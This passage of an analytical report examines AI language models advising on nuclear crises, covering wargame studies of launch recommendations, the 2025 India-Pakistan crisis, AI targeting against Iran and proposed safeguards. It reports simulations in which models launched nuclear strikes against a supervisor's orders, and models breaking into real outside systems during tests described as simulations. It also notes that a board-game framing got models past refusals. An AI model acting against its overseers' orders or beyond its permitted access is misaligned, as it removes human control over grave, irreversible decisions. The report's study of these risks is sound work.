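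Small chances also add up over a long crisis. If a model had a 2% chance of recommending nuclear use each time it was consulted, 20 independent consultations would have a 33% chance of producing at least one such recommendation. Each consultation would be like a unit of time in Schram's model, with 2% as the hazard rate. But we can't use an average rate from the benchmark as the hazard rate for a real crisis, because a model might almost never recommend nuclear use in most situations and do so often in a few.

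Bad advice leads to escalation only if someone acts on it. AI Frontiers argues that leaders would not blindly follow a machine against their own judgement, and reports that 3% of Americans think people should trust information from AI almost all of the time. This is a good argument against the idea that a president would obey a chatbot. It is less persuasive about the staff a president relies on, since the false report about the Chinese ship came from an analyst.

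Human advisers are inconsistent too. Jensen and colleagues did not test their scenarios on people, so their study cannot show whether the models are less consistent than a group of officers. But officers usually know that their colleagues disagree. If every office in a government uses the same model, several offices may get the same bad advice and treat their agreement as confirmation that it is right.

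### Rewording a question or changing its language

Engineers can reduce this randomness by lowering a setting called temperature, which controls how much chance affects each word choice. The model would then give the same answer more often, but that answer would be no less arbitrary. In *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* (2024), Shrivastava and colleagues let models describe their plans freely in a simulated crisis and measured how much the plans differed in meaning. For most of the models, rewording a prompt without changing its meaning could alter the plan more than the randomness from temperature did. Some of the plans had little or nothing in common.

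Translation can have even larger effects. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) asked nine models to advise a nuclear-armed country in the last round of an invented contest over a resource. The rival had no nuclear weapons and could not retaliate, so launching guaranteed victory. The prompt mentioned neither civilians nor ethics. Depending on the version, the country was losing badly, level with its rival or already certain to win. Touchent asked each question 30 times in each of four languages.

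| Model and situation | English | Japanese | French | Portuguese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, losing | 97% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, level | 93% | 17% | 90% | 97% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, already winning | 40% | 0% | 0% | 17% |
| Gemini Pro 3.1, already winning | 53% | 13% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2, already winning | 100% | 97% | 100% | 93% |

The figures are the shares of answers that recommended a launch. Claude Sonnet launched far less often in Japanese when launching was not the only way to win. Using Japanese had little effect on five of the nine models, four of which launched in nearly every case in every language. Other languages could make a model more likely to launch. When Gemini Pro was already winning, it launched in about half of the English runs but in every French and Portuguese run.

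Touchent then kept the prompt in English and told Claude Sonnet which language to reason in. When the model was already winning, it launched in 93% of runs when told to reason in English and 37% when told to reason in Japanese. Both groups read the same English description of the contest, so a faulty translation of that text cannot explain the difference. But telling the model to reason in English, which it had presumably been doing anyway, raised its launch rate from 40% to 93%, about as much as the difference between the two languages.

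Touchent suggests that Japanese writing about nuclear weapons reflects memories of the atomic bombings, so a model that reasons in Japanese draws on texts about victims. Claude did use more moral language in Japanese than in English. Even in English, when it was already winning, it launched in 1 of the 13 runs where its reasoning used moral terms and in 11 of the 17 where it did not. The explanation is plausible but unproven, because no model mentioned Hiroshima or Nagasaki and the moral language may accompany the decision without causing it.

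A state that tested a model in English might learn little about the advice the same model would give an ally or rival using it in another language during a crisis. The state might also misjudge its own system if translated intelligence reports or a routine instruction to "think carefully" changed the model's advice.

### One model in three studies

Newer models have since replaced all the models in these studies. Payne expected this, and the later studies already included newer versions, such as Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini Pro 3.1 in Touchent's study. Newer or more capable models were not consistently more restrained. When neither side was ahead, Claude Opus 4.6 never launched in English, while Gemini Pro 3.1 always did. When the country was losing, the small Claude Haiku 4.5 launched in only 10% of English runs, compared with 90% for Opus.

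*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* also describes simulations in which models launched nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders and better reasoning did not reduce such risks. Governments therefore can't assume that the next model will be safer or have the same faults as the last one, so they would have to test each new version.

All three of the 2026 studies used GPT-5.2, so comparing them can show how much the task matters when the model stays the same.

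| Task | What GPT-5.2 did |
|---|---|
| Payne's games without a deadline | Reached 450 or more in 17% |
| Payne's games with a deadline | Reached 450 or more in 100% |
| Touchent's defenceless rival, in English | Launched in 100% of answers |
| Jensen and colleagues' escalation scenarios | Recommended nuclear use in under 2% of answers |

These results are compatible because the studies tested models under different conditions. Touchent removed every practical reason for restraint, and also described the task as a board game because several models refused to answer direct questions about nuclear strikes. Jensen and colleagues offered non-nuclear options in varied and more realistic situations. In Payne's simulations, the consequences of a model's moves carried over for many turns. Someone who had read only one of the studies could conclude that GPT-5.2 avoids war or that it readily chooses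 it, depending on the study. A useful safety test would have to reproduce the prompts, documents and time pressure of a particular military staff, and none of these studies did.

### From models to leaders

Simulations like these can show how language models that might advise leaders tend to behave, but not how leaders do. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, argue that such simulations should not count as wargames in the usual sense, because wargames are meant to study human judgement. A model has no career, family or country to lose. Researchers also cannot question it afterwards as they would a human player, because the reasons it gives may not be what produced its answer.

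Panda and Reddie have a plausible explanation for why models escalate. Models learn from published writing, and the classic books on nuclear strategy are mostly about threats and resolve. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on being believed. Officials express their doubts in private, so few of those doubts end up in the text models learn from. Panda and Reddie suggest that strategists should write more about how to accept defeat when the alternative is nuclear war. Nobody has tested whether adding such texts to the training data would change a model's advice.

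Leo Keay is more hopeful about using models to study real strategy. In RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, he agrees that abstract games are a poor guide to real escalation, and describes hundreds of runs of more detailed scenarios, including a war over Taiwan in 2030. When a side used nuclear weapons, it was usually about to lose the conventional war in one region, rather than facing a threat to its survival. Nuclear use tended to stay limited, and most of the wars ended in stalemate, a pause or hard bargaining.

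Keay notes that exercises with people and his own political analysis reached similar conclusions. But he had given the model military doctrine, historical cases and lessons from wargames, so the agreement partly reflects those inputs. If the experts who wrote those texts are wrong about when a government would use nuclear weapons, the model will probably repeat their mistake in every run. Running the model hundreds of times can show what follows from the experts' assumptions, but it is not equivalent to observing hundreds of wars.

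Panda and Reddie see more promise in models that support human players, for example by writing scenarios, suggesting how an enemy might respond or sorting through notes after a game. Jensen and colleagues want researchers to study people and models working together. In an experiment, some teams of officers could get advice from a model, others could get the same advice from a person, and the rest could get none. This would test whether a model's tendencies change what people do, which games between two models cannot show.

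## Recent conflicts, AI systems in use and safeguards

From 7 to 10 May 2025 India and Pakistan attacked each other with missiles, drones and artillery. Fewer than 200 people died, but it was the most serious crisis between them in decades. Both armed forces were adopting AI, and forged videos spread online during the fighting. Researchers can therefore compare what the two governments did with the dangers that appear in models, experiments and simulations.

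### Four days in May 2025

On 22 April, gunmen killed 26 people at a tourist site in Pahalgam, in Indian-administered Kashmir. India accused Pakistan of sponsoring the attack, which Pakistan denied. Early on 7 May, India struck nine sites that it said terrorists used. According to the Stimson Center's *Four Days in May* (2025), India spared Pakistani military targets to show restraint. India probably lost several aircraft within hours, perhaps because it had left Pakistan's air defences alone.

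Over the next two nights Pakistan apparently sent waves of drones into India, and India replied by attacking air-defence radars. Both sides escalated sharply on the night of 9–10 May, when India hit at least 11 military sites, many of them airbases, and Pakistan fired conventionally armed ballistic missiles. Before this conflict, India had never used cruise missiles against Pakistan, and Pakistan had never fired such ballistic missiles at India.

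One of India's targets that night was Nur Khan, an airbase near Pakistan's capital, Islamabad. The base shares a large military compound with the organisation that plans Pakistan's nuclear operations, whose offices are more than a kilometre away. The crisis ended about 14 hours later.

| Time in India, 10 May | Event |
|---|---|
| About 2:30–3 a.m. | India strikes Nur Khan |
| 8 a.m. | Reuters reports that Pakistan has called a meeting of the body that oversees its nuclear weapons |
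| 9:15 a.m. | Pakistan's head of military operations phones his Indian counterpart, who does not answer |
| 11 a.m. | Pakistan's defence minister denies that any such meeting is planned |
| 1:15 p.m. | The two officers speak |
| 3:30 p.m. | They agree on a ceasefire |
| 5 p.m. | The ceasefire takes effect |

The United States had at first kept its distance, and on 8 May Vice President JD Vance called the conflict "fundamentally none of our business". The next day he phoned India's prime minister to warn of a high probability of dramatic escalation, because new intelligence had alarmed American officials. He called several hours before the strike on Nur Khan, so the strike can't have caused their alarm. Secretary of State Marco Rubio then passed messages between the two governments. India says the two militaries settled the ceasefire themselves, while President Trump said the United States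 had mediated it. Both accounts may be partly right, since the officers made the agreement but Rubio seems to have persuaded Pakistan to seek it.

### How the two sides misread each other

*Unpacking the May 2025 India-Pakistan Crisis* (McClafferty, 2026) draws on interviews with 30 experts and former officials from both countries and concludes that most of the escalation was deliberate. The strike on Nur Khan carried the greatest risk of inadvertent escalation. Former Indian officers said India had not aimed at nuclear facilities, but one described hitting a target so close to a nuclear site as a message that India could reach anywhere in Pakistan. Pakistan's leaders could have taken the strike as the start of an attempt to cut them off from their nuclear weapons.

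Rana Sanaullah, an adviser to Pakistan's prime minister, later said the military had 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether the cruise missile flying towards Nur Khan might be nuclear. The remark, reported in NDTV's *Had 30-45 Seconds To React* (2025), is a politician's claim rather than a technical finding, but the figure is plausible. The BrahMos missile travels about a kilometre a second, so a radar that first detected it 30 to 45 kilometres away would have given that much warning. Nobody could make a considered decision about nuclear war in that time, so in practice Pakistan could only wait to see what kind of warhead exploded.

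Pakistan's official denial caused one of the clearest misunderstandings. Its military spokesmen repeatedly said that Pakistan had sent no drones on the first two nights. Pakistanis who believed them saw India's attack on the radars as new aggression, although India meant it as a reply. India also described the reply as equal in intensity to Pakistan's drone attack, but Pakistan had sent its drones towards fairly small Indian cities, while India attacked targets in Karachi and Lahore, Pakistan's two largest cities. The Stimson Center study argues that by the last night neither side could have been sure whose turn it was to strike.

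India's choice of radars as targets could also have been misread. Each radar it destroyed made its next air raid easier, so a limited reply could look like preparation for a larger attack. There is no public evidence that these radars helped to warn of nuclear missiles. If they had, India would have weakened its rival's warning of a nuclear attack, as A did in the invented crisis over the strait.

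McClafferty places the conflict in Bell and Macdonald's stability-instability category because both sides saw little reason to use nuclear weapons first and believed they could control events. This confidence encouraged them to take greater risks with conventional weapons. But much of the evidence comes from statements made afterwards, when both governments were claiming victory and had reason to say they had been in control. The absence of nuclear war is also weak evidence, since even a dangerous crisis will usually end without one.

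India and Pakistan have drawn opposite lessons from the crisis. India's government says it has shown that it can punish Pakistan with conventional weapons despite the nuclear danger, while Pakistan's government says its response denied India the freedom to do so. If both are confident that they managed the escalation, they may go further next time. Pervaiz notes in *One Year After Pahalgam* that the crisis brought the first deep strikes across the international border since the two countries openly became nuclear powers. One of McClafferty's interviewees expected the next confrontation to begin at the level of escalation where this one had stopped.

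### False and forged material

One well-documented forgery showed Pakistan's chief military spokesman appearing to admit the loss of two aircraft. Bellingcat's *India-Pakistan Conflict* (2025) traced the video to footage of a press conference from the previous year, to which someone had added new audio. Several large Indian news outlets had already reported the admission as real. Komar describes two deepfakes in which President Trump seemed to threaten to destroy Pakistan if it attacked India. A fact-checker in Delhi, quoted in the Reuters Institute's *Truth is the casualty*, said it felt as if a month's worth of misinformation had arrived at once.

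A more alarming story has much weaker support. *How AI-Powered Disinformation Could Ignite a Nuclear Crisis in South Asia* (2025), an opinion article in Modern Diplomacy, says that forged audio of a senior Pakistani commander declaring a nuclear alert spread after the strike on Nur Khan. The article gives no source. *The Algorithm and the Bomb* (Nazir and Imtiaz, 2026) repeats the story but cites only that article. Without the recording or a fact-checker's account of it, the story should not count as evidence that a deepfake brought the two countries closer to nuclear war.

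Other nuclear rumours did spread. Social media users claimed that India had hit a nuclear storage site in Pakistan's Kirana Hills and caused a radiation leak. India's air force denied attacking the site, and at least one of the supposed videos came from another conflict. Geo News' *Fact-check* exposed a forged Pakistani government notice about a leak, but it was dated 13 May, three days after the ceasefire.

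None of this material is known to have changed a military decision. RUSI's *Operation Sindoor and India-Pakistan's Escalated Rivalry in Cyberspace* concludes that online hostilities, including disinformation campaigns, did not contribute to the military escalation. False statements by officials may have been more dangerous. Shortly before the strike on Nur Khan, Pakistan's chief military spokesman announced that India had fired six missiles that landed in its own state of Punjab. No evidence seems to support this. Pakistan may have wanted an excuse to fire ballistic missiles, or it may have detected signs of the coming Indian attack and misunderstood them.

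### AI in the Indian campaign

India's army says it made heavy use of AI. ThePrint's *Op Sindoor is India's first AI-enabled operation* reports a briefing by Lieutenant General Rajiv Kumar Sahni, who ran the army's information systems during the fighting. He said the army used 23 applications and trained AI on 26 years of data about Pakistani forces. Combined with live surveillance, this let the army predict with 94% accuracy where a particular gun or missile unit would be near the border. He also said humans remained in control. These are the army's own claims, and Sahni did not explain how it measured the accuracy.

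Nazir and Imtiaz take the figure to mean that one strike in 17 could be wrong. But the claim was about predicted locations, and a wrong prediction might send a shell into an empty field or lead to no strike at all. A few errors could still matter a great deal. If an army attacked 200 predicted positions and the predictions were 94% accurate, about 12 would be wrong. If each error had a 5% chance of hitting something with a nuclear role, the chance of hitting at least one such target would be 46%. South Asian Voices warns that rocket, artillery and missile systems can look similar to sensors, so software could mistake a nuclear-capable launcher for an ordinary one.

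There is no public report that AI chose Nur Khan air base as a target, and India's air force presented that night's strikes as a deliberate message. The most dangerous strike of the conflict therefore seems to have been a human choice. Khan (2026) writes that AI does not yet run nuclear launch systems in South Asia, but argues that its use in conventional forces is already leaving leaders less time to decide. That may be true of planning and targeting. But when Pakistan had the least time to decide, the cause was the missile's speed, which did not depend on whether software helped choose the target.

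### Targeting in the war on Iran

The American campaign against Iran that began on 28 February 2026 offers clearer evidence about AI and speed, although Iran has no nuclear weapons. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites senior US officials who said the Pentagon relied on the Maven Smart System. This program combines data from many sources, and it helped officers identify the most important targets and choose weapons for them. According to DefenseScoop, the head of US Central Command also confirmed the use of advanced AI tools but did not name them. He said humans would always make the final decision to shoot.

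Reports about Anthropic's model Claude are less certain. Free Malaysia Today's *US uses Anthropic AI, B-2 bombers and suicide drones in Iran strikes* (2026) relies on a source who said the Pentagon used Claude during the attack. Defence officials said AI supported intelligence work, but its exact role remained unclear.

CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* reports that Maven helped to strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times what was possible before the system existed. South Asian Voices counts 2,000 targets in the first four days and calculates that this was 45 times the pace of the earlier campaign against Islamic State. Software can't explain all of that difference. If both counts are right, the pace fell to roughly 330 targets a day after the first day, which suggests that planners had prepared many of the first targets in advance. A state also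 has far more fixed military sites than Islamic State had.

The school in Minab was struck on the first day. The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026) reports at least 175 deaths, most of them children, and cites a preliminary US military finding that the United States was responsible. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) says the reported findings also attributed the strike to outdated targeting data.

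It is still unclear how much AI contributed to the strike. The Bloomberg investigation said that planners had relied too heavily on an AI targeting system. But The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) cites three CNN sources who said that the Pentagon's target-development platform contained repeated alerts to recheck the old intelligence, and that officials ignored them to save time. Both accounts could be true, because people in a hurry may accept a computer's list of targets and still ignore its warnings about the list. If CNN's sources are right, a better on-screen warning would not have been enough to prevent the strike.

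### AI in nuclear command

Governments have revealed much less about AI in their nuclear forces. In November 2026 Agahi described the American early-warning system as semi-automated, meaning that software detects and tracks possible missile launches and human operators interpret the results. This kind of automation does not require machine learning. Participants in a Federation of American Scientists roundtable in February 2026 said that AI was already present in some parts of nuclear command, but the published summary does not identify the systems.

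Other uses are still being planned. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit has announced it wants software that combines satellite, radar and other intelligence and finds connections analysts might miss. The United States expects to spend nearly $1 trillion on its nuclear forces over ten years, and new command and communication systems are a major part of that. Decisions about where to use AI in these systems could therefore last for decades.

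The roundtable's participants saw less risk in research and development, where AI might simulate how warheads age, than in software that helps leaders decide, where they thought the risk could be extreme. Maintenance software is easier to test than decision software, because engineers can inspect a part that it reports as faulty.

### Why human control is not enough

In November 2024 President Biden and the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. France, the United Kingdom and the United States had jointly promised in 2022 to maintain human control. SIPRI counts just over half of nuclear-armed states as having made such a commitment, and these four countries are most of them. Pakistan has warned at the United Nations that AI in nuclear weapon systems could cause miscalculation and accidents.

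Such a pledge is meant to prevent a launch that no person has ordered. This could matter a great deal, as the example based on the survey of British MPs showed. But there is little evidence that a pledge changes what a government builds, and a rival cannot easily check the software. Nazir and Imtiaz add that the Biden-Xi agreement covers the final decision but not the systems that inform it.

Those systems can mislead the person who decides. In the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, Isabelle Williams argues that it's unclear what human control means if leaders depend on AI-generated assessments or have so little time that they must rely on AI to keep up.

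For example, a program might propose 1,000 targets, of which 60 are wrong. An officer with recent photographs from another source might catch 80% of the mistakes, leaving 12. An officer who sees only the program's own summary might catch 5%, leaving 57. A human makes the final decision in both cases, but the second officer has almost nothing to check the program against. Having little time also makes mistakes harder to catch. Israeli personnel reportedly spent about 20 seconds verifying each target identified by a system called Lavender. At that rate, one person could approve 1,000 targets in less than six hours.

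A president warned of a nuclear attack is more like the second officer, because he sees a summary rather than the satellite's heat measurements or the raw radar signal. If the summary is wrong, he can decide carefully, with full authority over the weapons, and still start a nuclear war by mistake.

### Where each safeguard acts

Other safeguards change the information a leader has or what the leader stands to lose by waiting. The earlier example of small changes that combine shows the difference. After a forged video, heavy conventional losses and a false satellite alarm, B's leader put the chance of attack at 54%, just above the 53% threshold for striking.

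| Safeguard | Chance of attack after the alarm | Strike threshold | B's best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54% | 53% | Strike |
| A human must decide | 54% | 53% | Strike |
| More time, but no new information | 54% | 53% | Strike |
| Weapons that survive better | 54% | 69% | Wait |
| An independent radar that detects nothing | 1% | 53% | Wait |
| A hotline call that halves the suspicion B had before the alarm | 37% | 53% | Wait |

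The fourth row assumes that safer weapons reduce B's loss from being struck first from 100 to 80.

Survivable forces have the strongest support from theory, and they help even when the leader's information is wrong. The evidence from wargames is more indirect, but it suggests that protecting the nuclear command system would make automatic launch and advance authority for local commanders less attractive. However, feeling safe may encourage conventional fighting, as McClafferty thinks it did in May 2025.

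Extra time helps only if someone uses it to learn something. Nazir and Imtiaz describe a proposal called "default to delay", under which a warning system would slow down when it detected an unusual signal, so that people had time to check it. A state with missiles hidden at sea could accept this more easily than one that might lose its whole arsenal during the delay. A participant in the Federation of American Scientists roundtable argued that the slowness of human diplomacy can calm a crisis. The events of the morning of 10 May 2025 are consistent with this. Three hours passed between the report of a nuclear meeting and the denial, and Pakistan spent part of that time working towards a ceasefire.

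Checking a warning against an independent source directly tests the belief that an attack has begun, and the American false alarm of 1979 showed that this can work. But the account of ignored alerts before the Minab strike suggests that people under pressure may skip a check if the system allows it. A nuclear warning system could show leaders the first alarm but not label an attack as confirmed until a second source had reported.

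### Agreements between rivals

A hotline can correct a wrong belief about what a rival intends, but a state that understands a rival's action may still find it intolerable. India and Pakistan used their hotline to agree on the May 2025 ceasefire. Four hours passed that day between Pakistan's first call in the morning and the first conversation between the two commanders. India says it had also used the hotline on 7 May to explain that its strikes were limited, but Pakistan still treated them as an act of war.

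One journalist close to India's government reported a further brief call, about Pakistani fears of an imminent attack on the port of Karachi. If this is true, Pakistan used the hotline during the fighting to check a specific fear, which is how a hotline could best prevent a preemptive strike. South Asian Voices suggests that the two countries should also use the hotline to explain targeting errors quickly, and should agree in advance which kinds of target are especially sensitive.

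Advance notice of missile tests prevents a rival from mistaking a test for an attack. India and Pakistan agreed in 2005 to notify each other before ballistic missile tests, but the agreement doesn't cover cruise missiles. In March 2022 India accidentally launched a BrahMos cruise missile into Pakistan. Covering cruise missiles too would not have helped, because nobody can announce an accident in advance. A notification system therefore also needs a way to report accidents within minutes. It needs regular tests of whether messages reach radar operators, because Norway's notice of a rocket launch in 1995 did not reach Russia's.

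In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on rules for ships and aircraft that met at sea. The rules banned simulated attacks on each other's ships, and the two navies met regularly to discuss incidents. Dangerous encounters became less common, although political relations were also improving. A similar agreement for autonomous systems could set minimum distances, require machines to identify themselves and oblige each side to report quickly when one of its machines had acted without orders. It would reduce accidental escalation and the tendency to treat every accident as deliberate.

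AI systems do sometimes act in unintended ways. Anthropic disclosed in September 2026 that its models had broken into real outside systems during security tests that their instructions described as simulations. But the agreement at sea relied on captains who could recognise a warning and turn away. Designers would have to build that ability into a drone and prove that it worked when the enemy was jamming its radio. A government might also blame a deliberate attack on faulty software. The machine's records could help expose the lie, but they could also reveal how the machine works.

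A state can carry out a fail-safe review without a rival's cooperation. Independent experts periodically examine the state's nuclear forces for ways a weapon could be used by accident, through a misunderstanding or without authority. The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants every nuclear-armed state to carry out reviews that cover AI. It warns that governments can no longer assume that systems behave as designed, that people make the important judgements, or that testing can reveal every serious fault. Past false alarms are good evidence that hidden faults exist, but they can't show how many a review would find. A review would also go out of date each time a government replaced the AI model the experts had examined.

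International agreements were not keeping up with these changes in 2026. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February. According to Nazir and Imtiaz, a political declaration on responsible military AI that the United States had launched under President Biden remained in place but received little attention. In September the Nuclear Threat Initiative was still calling for basic guardrails on AI in nuclear systems. Khan argued that India and Pakistan could reduce the risks from AI without a broad arms control treaty.

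Governments can also act alone. Participants at the Federation of American Scientists roundtable discussed clear limits on AI in launch decisions, special tests for software used in nuclear systems and regular reporting of incidents. A government could write such requirements into its purchase contracts, which would be easier than changing a system already in service.
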